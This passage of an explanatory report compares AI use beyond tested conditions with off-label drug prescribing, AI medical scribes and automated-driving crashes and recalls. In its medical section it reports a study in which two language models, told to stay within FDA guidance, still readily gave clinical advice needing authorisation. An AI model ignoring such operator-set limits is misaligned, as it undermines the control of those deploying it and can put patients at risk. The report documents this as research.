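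Developers may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A developer with private test records could compare them with its own logs to estimate what share of real tasks resembles nothing it has tested. That share is s in the earlier worked example, and none of these usage studies reports it.

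Logs are equally limited as evidence of harm, because they usually end when the session does. Anthropic can't observe whether people used the code, or whether the financial trades that some agents ordered took place. The Perplexity comparison measured quality by signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, which appeared after 1.3% of Computer requests and 2.9% of Search requests. This measure catches only the mistakes people notice straight away, and people working outside their own field are likely to notice fewer of them.

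Like incident reports, the logs don't record what would have happened without the agent, so they can't show whether wider use does more harm than good.

### Medical advice from general-purpose chatbots

Medical regulators generally treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment decisions, and they require evidence for that use. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, makers of general-purpose models say people shouldn't use them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly does. Unlike in most office work, these users are exceeding a limit that the maker has stated.

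Doctors also use language models for diagnosis. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described asking which other diagnoses might fit a patient's symptoms. Several formed their own view first and then used the model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A doctor who works in this order can supervise the model in a way that a patient alone at home can't. However, interviews only show what doctors believe they do, and professionals in another field, the consultants in the Boston Consulting Group trial, did worse with GPT-4 on a task where the model tended to give wrong answers.

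Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested whether instructions could stop language models from giving clinical advice that would require authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had not authorised any language model as a device for supporting clinical decisions. Weissman and colleagues told two popular models to stay within the FDA's guidance and then presented them with a range of clinical scenarios. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would require authorisation.

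The experiment shows that a written instruction was an unreliable way to limit these models, which matters to any hospital or software firm that relies on one. It doesn't show how often chatbots give such answers in ordinary use, because the researchers were testing whether they could induce them. It also doesn't show that the advice was bad, since a bystander in an emergency may be better off with correct advice than with a refusal.

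ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The ranking is based on experts' judgement about where harm is likely, not on a count of injured patients.

As people have turned to chatbots with medical questions, warnings in the answers have become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions of the sort patients search for online, asking each one three times. An answer counted as having a disclaimer when the model said outright that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 0.97% for the 2025 models.

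The starting figure of 26.3% comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the rate also fell across OpenAI's later models. The share of answers with a warning was 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Even the 2022 model gave warnings unevenly, adding them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

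Sharma and colleagues also gave the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and asked what each image meant. The table shows how often the 2025 models added a disclaimer.

| Model | Medical questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

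Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about images that included a warning fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But their 2025 results for individual models average about 10%, because Gemini still gave many warnings, so the decline is probably smaller than reported and depends heavily on the developer. The decline for medical questions is well supported, since the reported average matches the table.

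The researchers also defined disclaimers strictly. They did not count advice to see a doctor, although it may help a worried patient more than a statement that the model is an AI. They accessed the models through APIs, so a consumer app could have displayed its own notice. They did not test whether disclaimers change what people do. Dropping disclaimers changes little if readers ignore them, but if readers heed them, developers have removed a soft limit on medical use without necessarily validating the models for it.

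Among the image models, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. As a model improves, users see it fail less often, so they learn less from experience about the errors that remain. This weakens the argument a developer might make that a better model needs fewer warnings.

### Note-taking software that suggests diagnoses

A developer can also extend a product into a regulated use by adding a feature. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write up the notes. A scribe that only records the conversation generally falls outside the rules for medical devices. In 2025, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration found that some scribes had begun to propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not mentioned. Those proposals made the scribes medical devices, which need the regulator's approval before sale.

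A clinic that bought such a scribe to save typing may have had no reason to assess it again when the new feature arrived. The doctor was in the room and can easily check the notes, but checking a suggested diagnosis takes examination, tests or time. If doctors carry trust from one task to the next, as participants did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, they will trust the scribe's diagnoses because it transcribes well, although nobody has tested those diagnoses.

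The regulator's finding concerns what the software does. It doesn't establish that the suggestions were wrong or that patients were harmed, and some suggestions may have caught a condition the doctor missed. A maker could check the feature's accuracy before any doctor sees its suggestions, by running it on past consultations and comparing the suggestions with the diagnoses that later tests confirmed.

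## What off-label prescribing shows about use beyond approval

The logs of AI agents seldom show whether anyone tested the recorded uses. But a regulator approves each medicine for named conditions, and the maker lists them on a public label. Researchers can compare prescriptions with the label and sometimes find out what happened to the patients.

### Why doctors may go beyond the label

In the United States, a company must show the FDA through clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective for a particular use before selling it. The FDA decides which products reach the market, but the states regulate how doctors practise medicine. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may therefore prescribe it for other uses, and the only barriers are some software alerts and restricted distribution programmes. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical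 Devices* (2024), a law-review note, says that doctors who do this have a duty to rely on sound evidence, and that their patients can still sue for malpractice.

The rules for companies are stricter, since they may not promote a drug for unapproved uses. As Comanor and Needleman point out in *The Law, Economics, and Medicine of Off-label Prescribing* (2021), this means doctors can't learn about those uses from the company that makes the drug, which is one of the most likely sources.

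Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, give three reasons doctors prescribe off-label. Sometimes no approved treatment exists, which is common for children and pregnant women because researchers have historically left them out of trials for safety reasons. In other cases, the approved treatment has already failed, or the doctor expects a benefit based on theory or observational studies. Off-label use is also common in rare diseases and cancer, and *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites an estimate that doctors use 50% to 75% of cancer therapies off-label.

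A company can ask the FDA to add a use to a drug's label, but it usually has to pay for new trials first. According to *Repurposing existing drugs for new uses*, the makers of two-thirds of recently approved drugs never added a use.

The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 for depression, but American doctors now prescribe it mostly for insomnia. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that patients and insurers spent nearly $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, about ten times the typical $19 million cost of a trial for FDA approval. No company has much reason to run that trial because trazodone is a cheap generic drug. A good result might mainly attract competitors, while a bad one would reduce sales. After years of widespread use, experts still disagree about whether trazodone works for insomnia. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews concluded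 that it is effective.

Even on-label use can fall outside the validated conditions, because a label can be broader than those conditions, just as an operational design domain can. Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals*, examined 105 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2017. For 21 of them, the approved use included kinds of patients that the main trials had left out, most often people whose disease was milder or more severe than that of the trial patients.

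### How much prescribing is off-label

The best-known estimate comes from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a nationally representative 2001 survey of American doctors, who reported their patients' diagnoses and the drugs they prescribed for them. For 160 common drugs, the researchers classified each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or no support.

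About 21% of the use of these drugs was off-label, and 73% of that off-label use had little or no support. So roughly 15% of all use was both unapproved and poorly supported. The off-label share varied greatly between drugs, reaching 83% for gabapentin, an anticonvulsant. The poorly supported uses lacked good studies, so some of them may have worked.

Later estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, matched 1.6 million prescriptions from an American household survey with a database of approved uses. They first counted a prescription as on-label if the FDA had approved the drug for any condition the patient had, and then, under a stricter definition, only if it had approved the drug for the condition linked to that prescription. Berger, Chandra and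 Garthwaite, in their 2021 draft *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, looked at drugs soon after launch, when they have the fewest approved uses. *Effects of the Off-Label Drug Prescription in the Paediatric Population in Spain* covers more than 150 million prescriptions for under-18s.

| Study | What it counted | Off-label share |
|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | 160 common drugs, US, 2001 | 21% |
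| Blankart and Lichtenberg | Outpatient prescriptions, US, 2016–2021 | 25%, or about 44% by the stricter definition |
| Berger and colleagues | New drugs six months after approval, US | Up to 43% |
| Kadiyala and colleagues | Trazodone only, US, 2019 | At least 85% |
| *Effects of the Off-Label Drug Prescription in the Paediatric Population in Spain* | Under-18s, Spain, up to 2020 | About 7% |

These figures can't show whether off-label use is growing, because the methods behind them differ too much. In Blankart and Lichtenberg's data, off-label use fell from 27% in 2016 to 22% in 2021 under the looser definition.

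Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked whether patients had a contraindication, a condition that is a reason to avoid the drug. They found one for 49% of off-label prescriptions and 56% of on-label ones. These shares look too high to represent dangerous prescribing. A British study they cite found contraindicated use in only about 4 in 1,000 patients taking several drugs, so the American database may list contraindications very broadly. Still, a doctor can prescribe a drug for its approved purpose to someone who shouldn't take it, and a measure of off-label use would miss this.

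### Harm with and without good evidence

To find out whether off-label use harms patients, researchers need to know why a doctor prescribed each drug, but most medical records don't include the reason. The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* describes an electronic record system in Quebec that required doctors to enter the purpose of every new prescription, the reason for stopping a drug and the nature of any adverse event.

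Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues used this system to follow 46,021 primary care patients who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009 (*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, 2016). About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according to The Rheumatologist.

Eguale and colleagues found 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months with off-label use and 12.5 with on-label use. The difference is about one extra event for every 1,400 months of treatment. After they adjusted for differences such as age and the number of drugs taken, the risk was 44% higher with off-label use.

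The adjusted risk for off-label uses without strong evidence was 54% higher than for on-label use. For off-label uses with strong evidence, it was 10% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. That group included only about 3,400 prescriptions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% lower to 38% higher.

Some of the excess may come from differences between the patients. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the researcher Dreischulte notes that people who receive off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable already, which may be why trials excluded them. Doctors may also save drugs with weak evidence for patients who have run out of other options. Statistical adjustment corrects for these differences only if they are in the records. The study also counted only harms, so a drug that caused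 some side effects but relieved serious pain would look worse than it was.

Even so, the results suggest that the strength of the evidence is a better guide to risk than approval status is. Off-label use backed by strong evidence is outside the approval but arguably inside the validated conditions. Counting all off-label use therefore overstates how much use is untested.

The evidence also has to be the right kind. Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy, approved for menopausal symptoms, to prevent heart disease. Kadiyala and colleagues recount that these doctors were relying on observational studies, which compare people who happen to take a drug with people who don't. A randomised trial later found that the treatment increased both heart disease and breast cancer.

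Rules on off-label prescribing can focus on whether evidence supports a use instead of whether the label includes it. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* describes the obstetrics department of one Chinese hospital before and after a new national law on physicians. The share of inpatient off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% in early 2021 to 9% in early 2022. Because the study covers one department and has no comparison group, it is weak evidence that the law caused the drop.

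### A clotting drug that outgrew its approval

Recombinant factor VIIa is a manufactured protein that helps blood clot. The FDA approved it in 1999 for people with haemophilia whose antibodies block the standard treatment. According to Drug Topics' *Recombinant factor VIIa*, military and civilian surgeons then shared stories of the drug stopping bleeding in other patients, and it gained a reputation as a miracle clotting agent.

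*Off-Label Use of Recombinant Factor VIIa in U.S. Hospitals* (Logan, Yank and Stafford, 2011) estimates from hospital discharge records that off-label use of the drug grew more than 140-fold between 2000 and 2008, while use for haemophilia grew less than fourfold. In 2008, 97% of roughly 18,300 hospital uses were off-label, mostly in heart surgery, injuries and bleeding in the brain. These figures imply that hospitals used it off-label fewer than about 130 times in 2000.

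This growth came from doctors extending the drug to new uses, not from any upgrade to it. Their reasoning was sensible, since a drug that stops one kind of bleeding might well stop another. About 27% of the patients who received it died in hospital, but many of them were already gravely ill, so we can't infer much about the drug from that figure.

Trials provided better evidence. *Systematic Review: Benefits and Harms of In-Hospital Use of Recombinant Factor VIIa* (Yank and colleagues, 2011) covered 64 studies of five off-label uses, including 16 randomised trials. The reviewers found no sign that the drug reduced deaths. In adult heart surgery, it caused about 5 more dangerous clots per 100 patients, and in brain haemorrhage 3 to 6 more per 100 at medium and high doses. Among injured patients, clots did not increase, and there were about 5 fewer cases of a severe lung condition per 100.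 The reviewers rated the evidence as weak for most outcomes.

The newest trial, reported in *Recombinant factor VIIa versus placebo for spontaneous intracerebral haemorrhage* (Broderick, Naidech and Elm, 2026), is stronger. It gave either the drug or a placebo within two hours to 626 patients with bleeding in the brain, chosen as the most likely to benefit. The drug slowed the bleeding, reducing the haemorrhage's growth over the first day by 3.7 millilitres, but six months later the patients who had received it were no less disabled than those given placebo. Life-threatening clots occurred in 15 of 328 patients on the drug and 4 of 298 on placebo, or roughly one extra case for every 31 people treated.

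The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. The result does not rule out a modest benefit or harm, and researchers are now testing the drug in patients at the greatest risk of continued bleeding.

The surgeons who saw bleeding slow down may have been right about that, but, at least for brain haemorrhage, they were wrong to expect patients to recover better as a result. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent if it counts finished tasks without checking whether they helped the customer.

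*The evidence for the use of recombinant factor VIIa in massive bleeding* shows that use of the drug levelled off in Australia and New Zealand from 2006 and dipped in Canada after 2008. By then doctors had been using it off-label for years.

### What a new approval does to prescribing

The closest thing to an upgrade in medicine is a new indication, where the regulator approves an additional use for a drug already on sale and the drug itself stays the same.

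In *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026) compared how often doctors prescribed a drug for a disease before and after the FDA approved it for that disease. Doctors could already prescribe the drug off-label, but approval still raised its use for that disease by 25% within a year. Their 2021 draft put the increase at 43%, so the estimated size of the effect depends on the analysis.

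In the draft's data, use didn't jump when companies registered the trials that later led to approval, which suggests that doctors responded more to the FDA's decision than to news of the research. The increase was about the same for drugs that insurers restrict and for those they don't, so easier payment probably wasn't the main cause. Approvals in a new disease area had the largest effect, while approvals that only modified an existing use had no significant effect.

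The result means a limit can influence behaviour even when nobody enforces it, since a new approval would change nothing if doctors ignored the label. But Berger and colleagues measured use for the newly approved disease, where there was now good evidence, so their result doesn't show whether confidence spread to diseases that remained unapproved.

A more direct case of such spread involves leucovorin, a form of vitamin B9 that doctors have long used against the side effects of the drug methotrexate. In September 2025, American health officials announced a plan to add a rare condition, cerebral folate deficiency, to its label. At the same press conference, they praised it as a treatment for autism, though only a few small studies supported that use.

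Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues tracked nearly all prescriptions that American retail pharmacies filled. Mostafavi reports in *More leucovorin prescribed to kids after federal officials touted its unproven benefits* that the share of children receiving leucovorin rose 46% in a single week, from 4.6 to 6.7 per 100,000. Use by adults didn't spike, so a general change in demand or supply probably doesn't explain the rise.

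However, the rise had begun long before the press conference. The weekly rate was only 1.0 per 100,000 children at the end of 2024, according to HealthDay's *December 2024 to 2025 saw significant increase in leucovorin dispensing* (2026). UC San Diego's *Leucovorin Prescriptions for Children with Autism Surged After Public Attention* describes a separate analysis of 838,801 autistic children. For about two years, doctors wrote around 34 leucovorin prescriptions per 100,000 visits. The rate started to climb around the time of a February 2025 television report about a child whose speech had improved. By August, before the press conference, it had risen about tenfold to 335. In November, after the press conference, it reached 835, about two and a half times the August rate.

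The planned label change and the officials' praise came at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The praise may well have mattered more, because it concerned autism directly. The records also don't show whether every child received the drug for autism.

Correcting the message did not undo the increase. CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* notes that the FDA's written announcement substantially corrected the claims from the press conference, but the weekly rate had still risen to 8.0 per 100,000 children by mid-December. In March 2026, the FDA approved leucovorin for a very rare genetic form of folate deficiency, but not for autism.

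None of these analyses measured whether the children got better or worse. Chua worries about false hope and families giving up better-supported therapies. Other researchers have suggested that the extra demand contributed to shortages for cancer patients.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Approval for one use can make a product seem trustworthy for others, and the user may not know which uses the approval covers. In a national survey, US physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. An office worker using an AI agent is probably no better informed about what it was tested for, since few developers publish this.

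Unlike an AI system, a drug stays the same substance from one year to the next, so studies of trazodone from the 1980s still apply to the pills pharmacies sell today. Any update can change an AI system, so evidence about its off-label use can go out of date before anyone has collected much of it.

American regulators have partly adapted to this. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a plan for future changes along with its application, and the device must remain safe and effective after each change. But the plan covers only changes the maker intends to make to the device, and a hospital can use an unchanged device on a different kind of patient. The 2024 law-review note criticises the FDA for not considering off-label use of AI devices at all. It proposes binding federal rules, with state regulators and private bodies covering what those rules leave out.

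In medicine, a trained and legally accountable prescriber also stands between the product and the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain, or lets an agent pay invoices, usually has no such person involved. According to the law-review note, this protection probably works less well for AI devices than for drugs, because doctors understand drugs better than machine learning and often can't tell how a model reached its answer.

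A manufacturer may share the blame if the professional between it and the patient makes a mistake. The note discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a case about the da Vinci surgical robot. The manual warned surgeons not to use the robot for prostate removal in obese patients, but a surgeon used it on one anyway. The patient suffered serious complications and died four years later. Washington's supreme court ruled that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. A buyer of AI software could similarly need to know its limits, since the buyer often decides which employees can use it and for what work.

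Medical records often show what happened to a patient but not why the doctor chose the drug, which is why Quebec's system was so useful. The logs of AI agents contain the request but rarely the outcome, so a developer who wanted to repeat Eguale and colleagues' study would have to follow up on finished tasks.

Testing an AI agent on a common office task is much cheaper than running a drug trial, so cost is a weaker excuse for leaving such a use untested. Cost remains a serious obstacle for AI in medicine, where testing whether patients benefit can take as long as a drug trial.

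Whitney and colleagues apply the off-label idea to AI that reads medical images. The FDA clears such software for a specific task and population, so using it for a different task or on different patients is off-label. These two kinds of off-label use need separate tests. For example, a hospital might use a tool for adult chest X-rays on children, which changes the population, or use it to look for a disease it wasn't built to find, which changes the task.

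Whitney and colleagues don't want to ban such use, because patients could lose benefits. They compare three models of ethical responsibility and favour one in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share the responsibility and plan ahead. But as has been the case with trazodone for years, the developer may have no reason to pay for a test whose result could shrink its market, and a single hospital may see too few cases to run one itself.

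## Accidents and recalls at the edge of the tested domain

Prescribing records cover thousands of patients but rarely show how any one of them was harmed. Accident investigators study a single event closely, and can often establish whether a system was outside the conditions its maker designed it for and who had taken it there. In some of the cases below, drivers used a feature on roads it wasn't designed for. In others, the developer sent its own cars onto new roads, or a carmaker enforced a limit that still allowed more than the car could handle.

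### Two Tesla crashes in crossing traffic

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S hit the side of its trailer at 74 mph. The trailer sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing trailer at 69 mph in Delray Beach, Florida, with the same result. Both Tesla drivers were using Autopilot, and neither they nor their cars braked.

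The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US accident investigator, examined both crashes. Tesla had designed Autopilot for places without cross traffic, and its manual limited use to highways and limited-access roads. The Delray Beach road had 34 side roads and driveways within five miles, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The Williston road was not a limited-access highway either, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Drivers could still switch Autopilot on because the software accepted any road with adequate lane markings.

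The limit in the manual reflected a real weakness in Autopilot, which could not reliably recognise vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that none of the carmakers it contacted had designed their automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. Trucks cannot turn across traffic on a limited-access highway, so a crash of this kind would be very unlikely there.

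The driver's inattention also contributed. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB found that he could have seen the truck in time to react. A geofence that kept Autopilot off that road, or a monitor that made him watch the road, might have saved him.

In the Delray Beach crash, the driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, too late for Tesla's monitor to warn him. At his speed, the first warning to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile. A geofence would have stopped him from switching on automatic steering there, but nobody can know whether he would have watched the road more closely while steering himself.

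In both cases, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield as part of the probable cause, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. In the Delray Beach case, it also listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. (The NTSB had asked carmakers for such restrictions in 2017, and Tesla took the view that domain limits don't apply to Level 2 systems.)

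The drivers took Autopilot outside its domain, but Tesla's software allowed this and gave them little reason to think they had gone too far. Before he reached the highway where he died, the Williston driver had spent almost 29 minutes with the cruise speed set to 70 mph on another road that Autopilot was not meant for. Nothing had gone wrong there, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict.

After the Williston crash, Tesla made the timing of Autopilot's warnings to hold the wheel depend partly on road type. This update addressed inattention, but drivers could still use Autopilot on the same roads. The Delray Beach crash happened nearly three years after the one in Williston.

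### Glare, fog and cameras

When a partially automated car crashes in fog, it is harder to decide who extended the system's use beyond its tested conditions. The driver may have set out in clear weather and received no sign that the fog had impaired the system's sensors.

NHTSA has been investigating this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also drives on city streets. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then, the investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, including one fatal crash. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes the upgrade as a step the agency must take before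 it can seek a recall.

NHTSA (2026) explains in its opening document that the engineering analysis focuses on whether FSD detects that its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver early enough to respond. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency found the system failed to warn drivers when common conditions such as sun glare and fog blinded the cameras. If so, the system failed to recognise that it had left the conditions it could handle, and the drivers did not knowingly ignore a limit. Recognising this is one of the abilities the University of York guidance asks developers to demonstrate.

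In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relies on Electrek's reporting, one request concerns a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the reduced-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Another is for material related to an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us".

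Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and relying on cameras. If radar had helped in fog or glare, this change may have narrowed the conditions in which the cars worked well, while owners went on driving in the same weather. The investigation has not established that this happened, but use can end up outside the validated conditions when those conditions shrink, even if people's habits stay the same.

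### Ford's geofence and what it allowed

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, checks the car's location and offers its hands-free mode only on mapped limited-access highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, and the car in front of the Ford swerved around it. The Ford hit the Honda and killed its driver. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Ford was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit two stationary cars, killing both their drivers. The table compares these crashes with the two Tesla crashes.

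| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | San Antonio, 2024 | Philadelphia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | Autopilot | BlueCruise | BlueCruise |
| Speed | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45) |
| Obstacle | Crossing truck | Crossing truck | Stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| Type of road | Outside the domain | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Inside the domain |
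| Deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ford's geofence kept hands-free driving away from crossing traffic, the hazard in both Tesla crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calls it a beneficial safety measure because it doesn't depend on drivers obeying a manual. But cars also break down or stop on motorways, a hazard that a limit based on road type doesn't address. The geofence also applied only to the hands-free mode. Drivers with their hands on the wheel could use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

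Hands-free driving was available up to 80 mph, although Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. At higher speeds, the sensors were more likely to misidentify a sign or an overpass as a stopped car, which could cause dangerous, unnecessary braking. Above 65 mph, only emergency braking could respond to a stationary vehicle, and it required strong agreement between the camera and the radar. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

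Public tests had not covered such speeds either. When Ford built these cars, American testers checked emergency braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and the European programme tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in those tests. Ford may have tested it at higher speeds itself, but BlueCruise's operational design domain (ODD) allowed hands-free driving at up to about 30 mph above the fastest published test.

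The manual did not mention that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so a careful owner would have struggled to learn this from it. It stated that emergency braking could detect other vehicles at any speed the car could reach, and warned that performance might be worse at night.

### The work zone in Philadelphia

Hands-free driving remained available in work zones unless lanes closed or became too narrow. Ford's cars had a feature that adjusted the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set it to allow as much as 20 mph above the limit. The Philadelphia car was going faster than that setting permits, so the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. With the feature on at that setting, the car could still have gone 65 mph through the work zone.

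Speed mattered because a car's stopping distance rises with the square of its speed. Under constant braking, the distance is

d = v² / 2a

where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. With hard braking on a dry, level road (a = 1 g), a car needs about 68 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 173 feet from 72 mph, not counting the time it takes to react. The Philadelphia car's sensors picked up the nearer stationary car 0.4 seconds before the impact, when it was only about 42 feet away, and the system wasn't confident enough to brake.

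The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. Braking can save lives even when it doesn't prevent a crash. In the NTSB's example, a car going 74 mph that starts to brake hard 146 feet before a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph, which reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

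In its probable cause, however, the NTSB names the drivers first. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and had looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds. Each short glance at the road reset the timer for the car's next warning. In Philadelphia, alcohol had impaired the driver, and cannabis may have made this worse. She was probably also using her phone, which she seems to have held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested a phone in that position, the driver-monitoring camera recorded looking at the phone as looking at the road.

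The NTSB listed the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing cause of that crash. For Philadelphia, its list of contributing causes included the driver's speeding and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise. The driver of the Honda in San Antonio had also been drinking, which may explain why the Honda had stopped in a traffic lane.

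We can't attribute these deaths to BlueCruise alone, because an impaired driver doing 72 mph through a work zone might have killed the same two people in a car without automation. But Ford's design left the driver to notice the stationary cars in conditions where its emergency braking was unlikely to help. It also let her choose a speed that made the cars harder to avoid.

The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever drivers use BlueCruise, and that it set speed tolerances that account for traffic, the road and what the system can handle. Together, these changes would limit the system's domain by speed and equipment as well as by place.

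### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to choose where to use the system. When they start using a new kind of road, the developer has widened the domain. In 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's own chronology:

- **11 and 19 April:** In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance.
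- **20 April:** A Waymo safety committee began to review these events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it identified and responded to closures.
- **18 May:** Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.
- **19 May:** The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.
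- **8 June:** Waymo decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles.
- **16 June:** It began to install an update.
- **25 June:** It began to resume freeway service, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a person had the new software.

The recall covered only cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver, so it is more closely connected to an upgrade in where the cars could drive than any of the crashes above are. A car that fails to recognize a construction zone may enter it at much higher speed on a freeway than on a city street.

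The first set of measures addressed one way the cars entered construction zones but left another, and did not prevent the May events. In Phoenix, the cars had missed signs for planned closures, which better information about closures could help prevent. In the Bay Area, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo's filing doesn't disclose how the company tested its cars in construction zones before it opened freeway service. Waymo may have tested too little, or it may have run many tests that happened not to include these arrangements of signs and cones. More trials of the same kind would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

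The number of recalled vehicles is also a poor guide to the amount of danger. Waymo reported the defect in 100% of the vehicles because they all ran the same software, but its chronology lists 13 events and mentions no collisions. The filing doesn't include the number of freeway construction zones the cars met in that period, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Thirteen wrongful entries would mean a rate of 1% if the cars had met 1,300 zones, and 0.01% if they had met 130,000.

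Shared software is probably also why seven cars made a similar mistake on one day. Cars with identical software may all misread the same set of cones, while human drivers would make different mistakes there. But Waymo owns its fleet, so it could restrict freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events and update every car within two weeks. Tesla and Ford's cars belong to customers, so the companies can't take them off a type of road by stopping a service.

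### A flood and a smaller domain

Waymo's other recall concerned water on the road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and gives loss of control as the risk.

The car's sensors worked, but its response was wrong, so better sensors would not have fixed the problem. Slowing down isn't enough if a driverless car then enters deep water.

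On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the domain by changing its maps and weather controls to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. A company that runs its own fleet can narrow the domain much faster than it can make the system handle those conditions, and it can reopen the excluded roads later. But passengers lose the service in bad weather, and some may then make a more dangerous journey by other means.

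### Agents with access to live data

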